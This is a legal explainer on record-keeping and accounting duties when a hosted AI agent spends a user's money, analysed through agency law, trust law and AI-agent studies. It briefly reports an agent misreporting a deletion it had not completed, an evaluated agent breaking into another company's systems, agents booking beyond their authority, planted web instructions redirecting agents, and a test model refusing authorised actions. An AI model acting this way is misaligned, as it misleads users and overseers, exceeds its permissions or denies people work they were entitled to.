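# Who must keep and disclose the records when a hosted AI agent acts for someone else

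## What records does a hosted AI agent leave, and who holds them?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as comparing flights and then buying a ticket, with little step-by-step direction. A hosted agent runs on servers operated by the company that offers it. It can spend its user's money, sign up for services and send messages in the user's name. Each task leaves records, including the user's instruction, a log of what the software did, a payment and a shop's order. When something goes wrong, people use those records to find out what happened and who should pay. Different companies hold them, and the user, who bears the results, may hold very few. The duties of human agents and trustees, the record-keeping rules for US securities firms, and the laws and bills that legislators are now writing for AI all bear on who must make, keep and hand over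 the records.

### The parties

The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent acts. The operator is the company that runs the agent, on its own or rented servers, and offers it to principals. The model developer trained the AI model on which the agent depends. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf: a hotel, an airline, a bank. (Calling the software an "agent" settles nothing about whether the law of agency applies to it or to its operator.)

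One firm can fill two of these roles. OpenAI both trains models and runs agents on them, but most operators build on another company's model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The majority relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, note that even more firms may be involved, since one may train a model, another serve it, a third wrap it in an application and others supply the tools it calls. Any of these firms may hold part of the record, and the principal has no contract with most of them.

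### Hosted agents and agents on the principal's own machine

OpenAI's cloud browser is a current example of a hosted agent. It lets ChatGPT browse from a separate computer in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A user can start a task and close the laptop, and the work continues until ChatGPT needs a sign-in, some information or a confirmation. The cloud browser keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions and takes none from the user's browser. The browsing history on the user's laptop will therefore not show the sites the agent visited.

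OpenClaw is an agent program that people can run themselves. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* gives the exact location of a database file that stores the conversation and the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other software. The transcript is append-only, meaning the program adds new entries at the end and doesn't change old ones. A principal who runs OpenClaw on a laptop can open that file without anyone's permission.

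Where the machine is located matters more here than the brand of agent. In OpenClaw's remote mode, the same database is on the remote host, and OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* says that checking a local Mac will not show its state. OpenAI also offers a browser inside its desktop app, and its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the user can follow each page as the agent works. Some products split the record, such as the Claude Science app. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* states that conversation history and files stay on the user's computer, while Anthropic stores logs of the calls to its model.

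That last arrangement is common, because many self-run agents still call a hosted model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the agent's code and tools may run entirely on the user's own infrastructure while the model calls pass through the vendor, which logs them against an account. They call whoever deploys the agent and holds that account the "operator", which in a self-run case is the principal. A principal who runs an agent at home has the fullest copy of the record, but the vendor still has its log of the model calls.

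### Dana's trip

The examples throughout use an invented case. Dana, a private individual, gives a hosted agent $1,000 to book a family trip and tells it to ask before making any single booking above $300. The agent makes bookings of $180, $420 and $90 and incurs a $10 fee. Dana disputes the $420 booking.

The three bookings and the fee total $700, which is $300 under the trip's budget. The dispute is about whether the agent asked Dana before it made the $420 booking and, if it did, what Dana answered. Five kinds of record are relevant to those questions.

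| Record | What it could show about the $420 booking | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation record | The budget, the $300 limit, any request for approval and Dana's reply | The operator; Dana can usually read the conversation |
| Action log | When the agent booked, through which service, and whether the request succeeded | The operator |
| Trace | The prompts, web pages and model outputs that led up to the booking | The operator; a separate model developer may hold the calls to its model |
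| Payment record | Amount, date and payee | The bank, card company or payment service that moved the money |
| Order record | What the agent bought, in whose name and on what terms | The counterparty |

The record of what a user authorised is usually spread across several places. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a setting controls whether the agent may visit a website, with choices from "always ask" to "always allow", but the user approves a booking or payment in the chat. Anyone reconstructing what the user had allowed would need the original instruction, the settings in force that day and the reply in the chat. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet browser, once given a task, went ahead without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent had for sensitive operations. With a product like Comet, the first instruction may be the only authorisation the user gives.

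Action logs record less detail. In the design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each entry contains the agent, the model, the time, the tool called and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the tool's arguments. The hash lets an auditor check that a given request is the one the agent sent, without exposing the request to everyone who reads the log. Dana could not learn from the entry alone what the agent had booked, so somebody must also have kept the request. For tasks that one agent passes to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation token (the digital credential under which the agent acted), the time and the outcome. If Dana's agent had handed the hotel search to a second agent, a log without those fields could leave it unclear which of the two exceeded the limit.

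A trace holds the content that an action log leaves out. OpenAI's *Tracing*, written for developers who build agents on its platform, describes a trace as the steps within one turn of work: model responses, tool calls and work delegated to other agents, each with its inputs, outputs, duration and status. Tracing is on by default for new sessions. The developer reads the results in a dashboard that belongs to the developer's account, so a customer of the developer would see the trace only if the developer passed it on. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such data, has different defaults. In April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommended recording the model's name and the amount of text it processed, but made recording prompts and outputs opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information. An operator that followed those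 defaults could tell from that data which model had run during Dana's task, but not what Dana had asked for.

The content matters because different faults can produce the same line in an action log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into faults in how a firm built the system, conditions around the task (such as hidden text on a web page that redirects the agent) and errors in the agent's handling of the task. The agent may have lost track of the $300 limit, or a hotel's page may have carried planted instructions, but the log reads "booking, $420, completed" in both cases. To tell the cases apart, Ezell and colleagues would want the prompts, the web content the model received, its written reasoning, its actions and the logs of the ordinary code around the model.

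An agent's written reasoning can be unreliable evidence. Cheong and colleagues review experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that had little to do with how they had reached their answers. The agent's own report of what it did is no more reliable. They cite an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from one memory file and they were still in the session. If Dana asks the agent whether it sought approval for the $420, its reply is newly generated text that somebody still has to check against a record made at the time.

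Ordinary commerce would produce the two remaining records even without AI. A payment record shows that $420 went to a hotel on a certain day, but it has no field for whether the buyer's software had permission. If the operator pays from a balance it holds for Dana, Dana's bank statement shows a single $1,000 transfer and none of the bookings.

The hotel's order record has the terms of sale, but the hotel may not know that it dealt with software. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from.

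### Why the records and the need for them part company

In the $420 dispute, the operator holds the records that both Dana and the hotel want. Dana wants the log and the trace. If Dana refuses to pay, the hotel wants proof that Dana authorised the purchase. A model developer separate from the operator sees the calls to its model but, as Chocron and colleagues stress, not the agent's actions in the outside world. Although the operator holds the most records, it has the least immediate use for them unless someone blames it.

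Dana cannot disown the booking just because a machine made it. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that under the federal E-SIGN Act, in force since 2000, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" formed it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Attribution depends on facts about permission, and most of those facts are stored on the operator's servers.

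How much an operator shows its users is largely a product decision. Of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, ten gave users detailed traces of their actions, six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool records, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The survey describes products at the end of 2025, and this market changes quickly. It relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, without hands-on testing, so some products may show more than their makers advertise.

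In a serious incident in 2026, two companies similarly each held half of the record. An AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its own evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected, because the traffic that Hugging Face saw gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. Both companies were well-resourced, whereas Dana starts with a chat window and a bank statement.

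### Five duties that people run together

"The operator should keep records" can mean at least five things, and an operator can do one of them faithfully while neglecting the rest.

The first task is to make a record. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* still describes the compliance logs that business customers could extract. These included conversations involving agent tasks but left out individual actions, such as using the virtual computer or sending requests to apps. No one can repair such an omission later. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a guide for organisations that deploy Claude, tells them to set up recording before members get access because the period before setup leaves permanent gaps.

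OpenAI keeps the data in its compliance log service for enterprise customers for 30 days, and a customer who wants it for longer has to download it continuously. With ChatGPT agent, chats and screenshots stayed until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. Under a rule like that, Dana could destroy the best evidence about the $420 just by deleting an old chat. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store logs for longer when an agent can make purchases through someone's accounts, even if nobody has yet reported a problem.

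A record that its holder can quietly edit is weak evidence in the holder's favour, which is why protection from alteration counts as a duty of its own. The append-only log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* relies on the organisation's signing key, and its guarantee that an agent cannot later deny a logged action lasts only as long as nobody steals that key. Many common tools offer less. *Right to History* (2026) observes that LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a human approves the next step, yet the pause produces no verifiable history. If Dana's agent ran on such a tool, it might have asked about the $420, and Dana might have said yes, and the operator would still have trouble proving either. (Tying one company's records to another's raises further technical problems.)

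An agent also traditionally has a duty to render an account, which means reporting to the principal what came in, what went out and what is left. Dana's would be short: $1,000 received, $690 spent on bookings, $10 in fees, $300 remaining. It would be accurate but would not address the point in dispute, so a principal may need the underlying records as well. Business customers are starting to get these records, but Dana is a private individual. Anthropic's undated notice *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that enterprise customers could retrieve transcripts of sessions in those two products, with prompts, responses and tool activity in one place. The feature was in beta and excluded several ways of running Claude Code. The enterprise audit logs described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* contain less. They list events and identifiers, and an organisation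 has to export the content of chats separately.

The last duty is owed to a regulator or a court, and it can cover material that the principal never sees. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers put redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and keep the complete ones for investigators who ask, because full logs contain personal data and sometimes trade secrets. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies have urged organisations that adopt agents to provide for logging and auditability, and Baker McKenzie expects regulators to want companies to explain what their agents did. Cheong and colleagues judge that existing logging serves debugging and falls well short of what legal accountability needs. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can still piece a single case together from platform records, server logs, financial trails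 and legal process. But every incident then needs its own investigation across several companies, which few people would start over a $420 hotel room.

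## Does the law of agency already oblige the operator to account?

If Dana had hired a human assistant to book the trip, the assistant would have owed Dana an account of the $1,000. That duty comes from the law of agency, which in the United States consists mostly of state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the case law in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Restatement is not binding by itself, but judges often take rules from it. It is much less clear whether the duty extends to a company that runs software for its customers.

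### What a human agent owes

Under § 8.12 of the Restatement, an agent must keep the principal's property separate from everyone else's and must not make it look like the agent's own. The agent must also keep and render accounts of money or other property received or paid out for the principal. *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (chief drafter), places these among an agent's duties of performance, which the two sides can change by agreement. An earlier version of the rule also applied "unless otherwise agreed", and an Arkansas opinion quoted it in a case faulting a store manager for failing to keep accurate records and account for the store's money. An operator can therefore avoid the duty to account if Dana agrees, and a checkbox may be enough to get that agreement.

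In *Matter of Djeljaj*, a 2012 New York estate case, the court accepted that not every agency relationship carries a duty to account, but held that an agent who receives money or other things for a principal must keep and render an account. An operator that takes Dana's $1,000 into a balance and pays the hotels from it fits that description well. If the AI agent instead types Dana's own card number into a hotel's website, the operator can argue that it never received anything. Dana could reply that § 8.12 also covers money paid out.

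Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal the facts the agent knows that are material to the agent's duties. DeMott includes facts about the agent's own conduct, and gives the example of *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), in which a Delaware court found that a chief executive might have breached the duty by keeping changes to a new deputy's pay package from the board. An agent need not pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, and a principal can choose not to receive certain information. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of the agent's acts, and lists no exceptions.

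Dana needs § 8.11 more than § 8.12 because a statement of the $1,000 would not show whether the agent asked before it spent the $420. Whether the agent asked also affects who bears the loss, because § 8.09 forbids an agent to exceed the authority the principal gave, and an agent who does so must compensate the principal for any resulting loss.

Some states specify a fuller account for people who act under a power of attorney, a formal document in which one person authorises another to act. Section 523.21 of the Minnesota Statutes requires them to keep complete records of every transaction, though they generally have to account only when the principal asks. Section 751.104 of the Texas Estates Code (2019) lets the principal demand an accounting that includes "each action taken or decision made by the agent", which would directly cover the approval question. Dana signed no power of attorney,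 so these statutes serve only as a comparison. A friend who held Dana's power of attorney in Texas would, if asked, owe a more detailed report than many agent products show their users.

### Whose instrument is the software?

The software cannot owe Dana an account. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, which includes a company but not a program. Comment e to § 1.04 treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (about 2006), DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee went off on a "frolic", but a program's user has no such excuse.

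This argument depends on who can hold rights and owe obligations, so it applies to AI agents even though they can do far more than a fax machine. Cheong and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They also reject the idea that the software could be a subagent, meaning a helper whom the operator appoints and who owes duties to Dana as well. A subagent must be able to answer for losses, and the software has no assets. It must also put Dana's interests ahead of the operator's, which the software can't do because a developer's instructions override the user's.

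Legislation on electronic commerce takes the same position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". DeMott points out that neither UETA nor the federal E-SIGN Act counts an electronic agent as a person, and that UETA's official commentary calls it a machine and a tool. These laws let a machine-made contract bind Dana, so the hotel can enforce the booking. But they do not settle what the company running the machine owes Dana afterwards, and they give Dana no right to an account.

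Section 10 of UETA may also help Dana. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, describes it as a right to repudiate a transaction after an error if the system gave no chance to confirm or correct it. Greenwood thinks this right could help a user whose AI agent buys without asking, and that a provider generally cannot remove it by contract. But the rule covers errors by a party to the transaction, whereas Dana's complaint is that the software ignored an instruction Dana had given correctly. Dana would also have to show that no confirmation request appeared, and the operator has the log.

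The comparison with a fax machine doesn't address who is using the software when it is hosted. Dana typed the instruction, but the operator runs the program on its own servers, writes its standing instructions and can switch it off. If Dana is the user, Dana booked the hotel personally with a rented tool, and the operator is something like a phone company. If the operator is the user, it booked the hotel for Dana, as a travel agent would.

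### Does the operator meet the definition of an agent?

Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must act loyally for another. It arises when one person shows assent to having another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. The parties generally don't need a written contract or any other formality. For the operator to be Dana's agent, each element must hold between them.

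Dana's assent looks easy to prove, since Dana asked the service to book a trip and handed over $1,000. The operator could object, though weakly, that Dana addressed a program and never asked the company to do anything. Someone who buys shares through a broker's app also just presses buttons, but the firm still receives the order. DeMott cites an 1896 New York case for the rule that a broker becomes the client's agent when the client places an order and the broker agrees to execute it.

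The operator's consent is harder to establish. It advertises a service that makes bookings, accepts the money and starts the job, which suggests consent, but its terms may deny it. According to DeMott, the overall purpose of the agreement decides the matter, not the label the parties choose. If that purpose is for one side to take legally significant action for the other under the other's control, a disclaimer of agency fails. DeMott cites *Samba v. iMesh* (2009), in which a client engaged a firm to find a business partner. The firm took an undisclosed fee from the company it recommended, and the court treated the firm as the client's agent.

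In agency law, acting on someone's behalf means affecting that person's legal position with third parties. A person does not become a principal just by expecting to benefit from another's work. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), which DeMott discusses, a company gave a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship, and the court held that the sponsorship did not make the company responsible for what he published. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives two examples closer to Dana's case. If a user asks ChatGPT to research cheap flights, no agency arises, because nothing the software does affects a third party. If the user books through an airline's own AI agent, the user is the third party, because the software acts for the airline. By this reasoning, the operator acts for Dana when it books a hotel room but not when it compares prices.

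Cheong and colleagues would also deny agency when a coding tool updates a user's blog, because the tool works under the user's name. Applied to Dana's hotel, that reasoning would relieve the operator of an agent's duty to account. It is unconvincing because human agents routinely sign contracts in their principals' names.

The last element is control. A principal must be able to give further instructions during the job and to end it. Dana set a $300 limit, and on most products could have sent another message or stopped the task. Cheong and colleagues argue, however, that control over an AI agent is divided among the several firms behind it, so it cannot give one user undivided loyalty. The operator could also cite *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not the state's agents, because they took no orders from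 the state and owed it no fiduciary duties.

Divided control is a serious problem for anyone who expects complete loyalty from the software, but a smaller one for the duty to account. A brokerage client does not control the firm's computers or compliance rules, yet the firm is still the client's agent for the order. Similarly, Dana needs to control the booking, not how the operator trains or hosts a model. The argument is weaker if the product doesn't let users set a spending limit or stop a purchase.

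For a task like Dana's, there is a reasonable case that the operator is the user's agent. That agency could be narrow. In an ordinary brokerage account where the client makes the decisions, the broker's fiduciary duties begin with an order and end when the broker executes it. On that model, the operator would owe Dana duties about the trip and the $1,000 without becoming Dana's fiduciary in everything else it does. But this is an argument by analogy, and Greenwood considers the law unsettled.

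### What operators have agreed to

On 19 April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four had an express clause denying agency, and none accepted an agent's duties. All of them put the risk on the user through warnings about accuracy, "as is" clauses and limits on liability. Anthropic's terms made users responsible for their inputs and all "Actions", and capped Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last six months of payments. Google's cap was at least $200 and xAI's at least $100, so the price of a $420 room could alone exceed the cap.

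OpenAI's agreement for business and developer customers went further, calling the two sides independent contractors and denying that either was the other's partner or agent. xAI's enterprise terms had a similar clause. Calling a party an independent contractor does little to show that it is not an agent, because many agents, including outside lawyers, are independent contractors.

*Loyal Agent Evals* claims more broadly in its introduction that AI providers "routinely disclaim" agency in contracts with users, but Greenwood's own survey supports this only for the business terms. An earlier draft attributed OpenAI's no-agency clause to ChatGPT's consumer terms, and Greenwood corrected this after checking the live document. As a consumer, Dana would therefore have faced no such clause in any of the four products. However, the sample is small, and all four are general-purpose assistants. A start-up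 that builds a travel agent on one of these models has its own terms, which would bind Dana instead.

A clause in the operator's terms stating that the app's activity page is the only record of transactions a user will receive could hurt Dana more than a bare denial of agency. A court that ignored the denial might well enforce this clause, because the parties can agree to change the duty to account. Agency law is stricter about loyalty. Under § 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect. An operator therefore could not rely on a vague clause in its terms to excuse secretly taking a commission from the hotel, though it could perhaps rely on one to excuse keeping sparse records.

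*Agents Aren't Agents* is pessimistic about consumers' chances against such clauses. Courts may refuse to enforce terms that remove basic duties of good faith and fair dealing, but that standard is vague, and a user relying on it has to hire a lawyer. States have made some duties impossible to waive for particular occupations, such as talent agents in California. Most jobs that people now give to AI agents have no such protection, although bills such as the AI AGENT Act would create statutory duties.

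### Should operators owe an agent's duties?

The argument that agency law already obliges the operator to account begins with the fact that operators invite customers to hand over a whole job, which saves time only if the customer doesn't watch each step. Cheong and colleagues conclude that if anyone is the legal agent, it has to be the company providing the service, with full responsibility for what its software does. They add that a company that advertises its product as capable of complex work should have to meet that standard.

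Yet they doubt that liability alone would protect users much, partly because a provider that fears lawsuits may discard its logs or split them among separate systems. If operators must pay for proven mistakes but have no duty to keep the proof, the operator that keeps the fewest records does best. Anyone who wants to make operators liable as agents would need to impose a record-keeping duty at the same time.

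Operators, on the other hand, can say that they supply a tool, that the user decides what to do with it, and that their terms put the risk on the user. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give a more careful argument against applying agency law directly to AI agents. In their example, a user asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora and soon finds it booked and paid for, much as Dana hoped. They argue that applying agency law directly is a poor way to manage the software that did this, because the software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent would. They would instead use the law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet that engineers build into the product.

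Part of their solution is the API, the interface through which one program requests services from another. An operator's payment interface could, for example, reject any charge above $300 that Dana had not confirmed, which would have prevented the dispute. They also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty, and to provide explanations that help users correct or reverse what an agent does. These proposals concern how the software should behave, and one could accept them all and still think that the company that took Dana's money should account for it.

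Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. Together with the economic theory of delegation, it identifies what tends to go wrong when one party acts for another, such as the agent knowing more than the principal or the principal leaving the limits of the agent's authority unclear. But Kolt doubts that usual remedies such as monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Dana could easily check three bookings, but a company whose agents make thousands of purchases a day might be unable to read even a complete account of them. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability.

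Greenwood would avoid the dispute by putting the duties in a contract. The operator would promise specific behaviour, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a separate file would hold the user's spending limits and approved sellers. There is a commercial precedent for this, since companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent because the privilege protecting lawyers' communications with clients can depend on it. Operators could evidently accept a limited agency if enough customers insisted, but Dana lacks the bargaining power that law firms have to insist on such terms.

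Greenwood tested the idea on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, by putting the duties and limits into its instructions. The model offered the user a chance to confirm in all 47 test scenarios. A second model, judging the replies more broadly, passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases, and most of the failures were refusals to do things the user had authorised. The test shows that a model can follow an instruction to ask first, but it covered only written replies, with no live bookings and therefore no transaction records to examine. Greenwood's list of contractual duties (to act, loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure) has no separate duty to keep accounts, so a contract written for Dana's purposes should add one.

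### What Dana could demand today

Dana's safest claim is under the contract. If the operator's terms or help pages promise a chat history, an activity log or an export, Dana can ask for it without proving anything about agency, as long as the operator has not already deleted the records.

Dana could also write to the operator as its principal and demand a statement of the $1,000 under § 8.12. In the same letter, Dana could rely on § 8.11 to ask whether and when the agent requested approval for the $420, and what Dana answered. This demand is strongest if the operator held the money itself, let Dana set the $300 limit and has no clause restricting the account. *Matter of Djeljaj* gives some support for asking for more than a summary, because the court connected an accounting with an interested party's right to examine the documents behind it. Those documents could include the action log. The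 full trace would be harder to get, because the operator might say that it contains confidential material belonging to a model developer or another customer.

The operator could simply refuse. Dana would then have to litigate an unsettled question over $420, possibly against a $100 liability cap.

An operator accused of withholding information from Dana should not succeed by arguing that Dana legally knew it already because the agent did. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, but that rule protects third parties and does not apply between principal and agent. DeMott describes a court rejecting the argument for this reason in *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), where a horse buyer's agent had hidden both the horse's history and the fact that he was also working for the seller.

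Dana should object to the booking promptly. If a principal doesn't object when an agent exceeds its authority, the agent may reasonably conclude that it now has wider authority. Dana could also ratify the $420 booking by accepting it after the fact, and so lose the complaint. But ratification requires Dana to know the material facts, so an operator that refuses to show Dana the log will find it harder to argue that Dana knowingly accepted the booking.

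## What must a trustee record and report, and can others hold the records?

A human agent's duty to account doesn't specify what the account must contain or when it is due, but trust law has more detailed rules. In a trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it to benefit someone else, the beneficiary. One person can be both settlor and beneficiary, as Dana would be if the operator held the $1,000 in trust. A trustee usually controls the records as well as the property, so trust lawyers have long dealt with Dana's problem.

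CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a chapter of an online casebook on trusts, explains that beneficiaries can hold a trustee accountable only if they know what the trustee had to do and what the trustee did. For Dana, those facts are in the authorisation record and the action log.

### What goes into the records and the report

Section 83 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts (2007) requires a trustee to keep clear, complete and accurate books and records of the trust's property and administration. The trustee must also give beneficiaries reports or accountings on request, at reasonable intervals. Most states impose similar duties by statute because they adopted the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model law. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, 36 states and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of it by 2022.

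Section 810 of the Code requires "adequate records of the administration of the trust" without defining "adequate". The official comment derives this requirement from the duties to act prudently and to report to beneficiaries. Florida's version, which appears in Public.Law's *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property*, requires "clear, distinct, and accurate" records instead. Because the records must cover the trust's administration, a trustee who kept only a ledger line showing $420 paid to a hotel would probably fall short. That line records what happened to the property but leaves out the request for approval and Dana's reply, which are part of the administration.

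Like an agent, a trustee must keep trust property separate from its own. An operator that held balances in trust for thousands of customers could invest them as one pool under § 810(d) if its records clearly showed each customer's share, but it could not mix in company money.

Section 813 requires the trustee to keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed. The trustee must also promptly answer any beneficiary's request for information about the administration, unless that would be unreasonable in the circumstances. At least once a year, and again when the trust ends, the trustee must send a report of the trust's property, liabilities, receipts and disbursements. The report must give the source and amount of the trustee's own pay and, where feasible, the market value of the assets. The drafters chose "report" over "accounting" to avoid implying that the document must be formal. Under their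 comment, even tax returns and monthly brokerage statements are acceptable if they are complete and clear enough for beneficiaries to protect their interests. By that standard, an operator's activity page could serve as a trustee's report if it showed the $10 fee.

The annual report usually satisfies the trustee's duty to inform, but some transactions require the trustee to warn the beneficiaries beforehand. In *Allard v. Pacific National Bank* (1983), a bank acting as trustee sold the trust's only asset, a piece of land in downtown Seattle, to the tenant for $200,000. The trust's terms allowed the bank to sell without the beneficiaries' consent, but the Washington Supreme Court held that it should have told them first. The Code's comment cites the case to support advance notice when assets are hard to value or replace. A hotel room is neither, so trust law alone would not have required the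 operator to warn Dana about the $420. The operator's duty to ask would come from Dana's $300 limit, which would be a term of the trust.

A trustee also can't decide which parts of the trust document a beneficiary needs to read. In *Fletcher v. Fletcher* (1997), trustees in Virginia refused to give a beneficiary the complete document, arguing that his mother had wanted its contents kept confidential. The court ordered them to produce all of it, and the Code follows the same rule. In Dana's case, the nearest equivalent to the trust document is the original instruction and the settings in force that day, and the operator would have to hand over both in full.

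### Which duties can the terms remove?

Under § 105 of the Code, the terms of a trust override most statutory rules, including the duties to report annually and to supply the trust document. The text as amended in 2001 protects two duties from being overridden in irrevocable trusts, which the settlor can't cancel. The trustee must tell the main beneficiaries aged 25 or over that the trust exists, who the trustee is and that they may ask for reports. The trustee must also answer requests for reports and for other information reasonably related to the administration. Since 2004 the Commission has marked both protections as optional for the states. The Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025) lets a trust's terms override the duty to keep beneficiaries informed and the duty to answer their requests.

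Dana might not benefit from the protected duties. Under the Code, a settlor can revoke a trust unless its terms say otherwise, and Dana could presumably call off the trip and ask for the unspent money. Neither protection covers revocable trusts, whose settlor can waive all reporting. Such a waiver is reasonable when the settlor chose it after talking to a lawyer, but less so when an operator placed it deep in its terms for customers.

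Under § 1008, a clause that excuses a trustee from liability cannot cover bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests. If the trustee drafted the clause, it is invalid unless the trustee proves that it was fair and that the settlor received adequate notice of it. A $100 liability cap in standard consumer terms might well fail that test. But § 1008 deals with clauses about liability, so it might not apply to a clause that only reduces the trustee's reports.

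The list of duties that the terms of a trust can't change does not include record-keeping, so a settlor could relax § 810. That might not help the trustee, who would still be accountable for its decisions and would have less evidence to defend them with. A beneficiary can also waive their own right to reports under § 813(d), and can withdraw that waiver for future reports. The waiver does not excuse the trustee for anything the missing reports would have revealed.

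### How reporting shortens the time to sue

Trustees have an incentive to report well because it can shorten the time beneficiaries have to sue them. Under § 1005 of the Code, a beneficiary has one year to sue for breach of trust after the trustee sends a report that adequately discloses a potential claim and states the deadline. Disclosure is adequate if it tells the beneficiary enough that they know of the claim or should inquire further. Without such a report, the beneficiary has five years from when the trustee leaves office, the beneficiary's interest ends or the trust ends, whichever comes first.

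States have changed the first of these periods. Kansas drafters preferred two years, while the Utah Legislature's *Limitation of action against trustee* (2025) allows six months. A trustee can be honest about a breach and still fail to meet the requirement to state the deadline. *Probate Litigation Quiz*, by the New Hampshire law firm McLane Middleton, describes a trustee who admits to misusing trust money but does not mention the time limit, so the beneficiary can still sue five years later.

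Under these rules, a statement from the operator that listed "hotel, $420" and gave the deadline would probably start Dana's one-year period, because Dana knew about the $300 limit and should have asked questions. A statement that listed "bookings, $690" probably would not. Neither statement would show that the operator had failed to claim a refund, because it would have no entry for money that was never received.

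A demand for an accounting may have no deadline. JD Supra's *Who Has The Duty To Prepare An Accounting When The Trustee Dies* cites *Estate of Erwin* (2021), in which a Texas appeals court found no authority for using the time limit on breach claims to block such a demand. So Dana could still be entitled to learn what happened to the $420 even if it were too late to recover it.

### What happens when the records are poor

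If a trustee's failure to keep proper records causes losses or costs, the Restatement makes the trustee pay for them. The failure may also cause a court to "resolve doubts against the trustee", according to a passage of the Restatement that JD Supra quotes. It seems fair for the trustee to bear the risk that nobody can later tell what happened, because the trustee, unlike the beneficiary, could have made a record at the time.

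*Jimenez v. Lee*, which the Oregon Supreme Court decided in 1976, is a standard teaching case. A grandmother bought a $1,000 savings bond for a baby girl's education, and one of the father's clients later gave the girl $500. The father put the money into bank shares and kept no separate records for the trust. When his daughter grew up and sued him, he produced a list of things he had paid for over the years, compiled mostly from old cheques for the lawsuit. The trial court dismissed her claim, but the Supreme Court held that he was a trustee and sent the case back for an accounting. He would have to prove that he had spent the money for the trust's purposes, and the trial court was to resolve all doubts against him.

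The same case shows several limits of the rule. The daughter first had to prove that her father held the money in trust, and his bad bookkeeping was not proof of that. The court also did not automatically award her the whole fund. Cheques he had gathered late still counted as evidence, and any payment he could justify would stand. The Restatement is milder than the Oregon court, because it says only that a judge "may" resolve doubts this way.

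A missing record counts against a trustee only if it leaves a fact in doubt. If the hotel's records show when the agent made the booking, a gap in the operator's log on that point does no harm. But no hotel or bank would have recorded Dana's approval, so a trustee-operator with no record of asking for it could lose on that issue even if Dana also had no proof that the operator hadn't asked.

### Dana's account

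A trustee's account traditionally lists everything the trustee received on one side and every proper payment on the other. The difference is what the trustee should still have, which for Dana's trip is $300.

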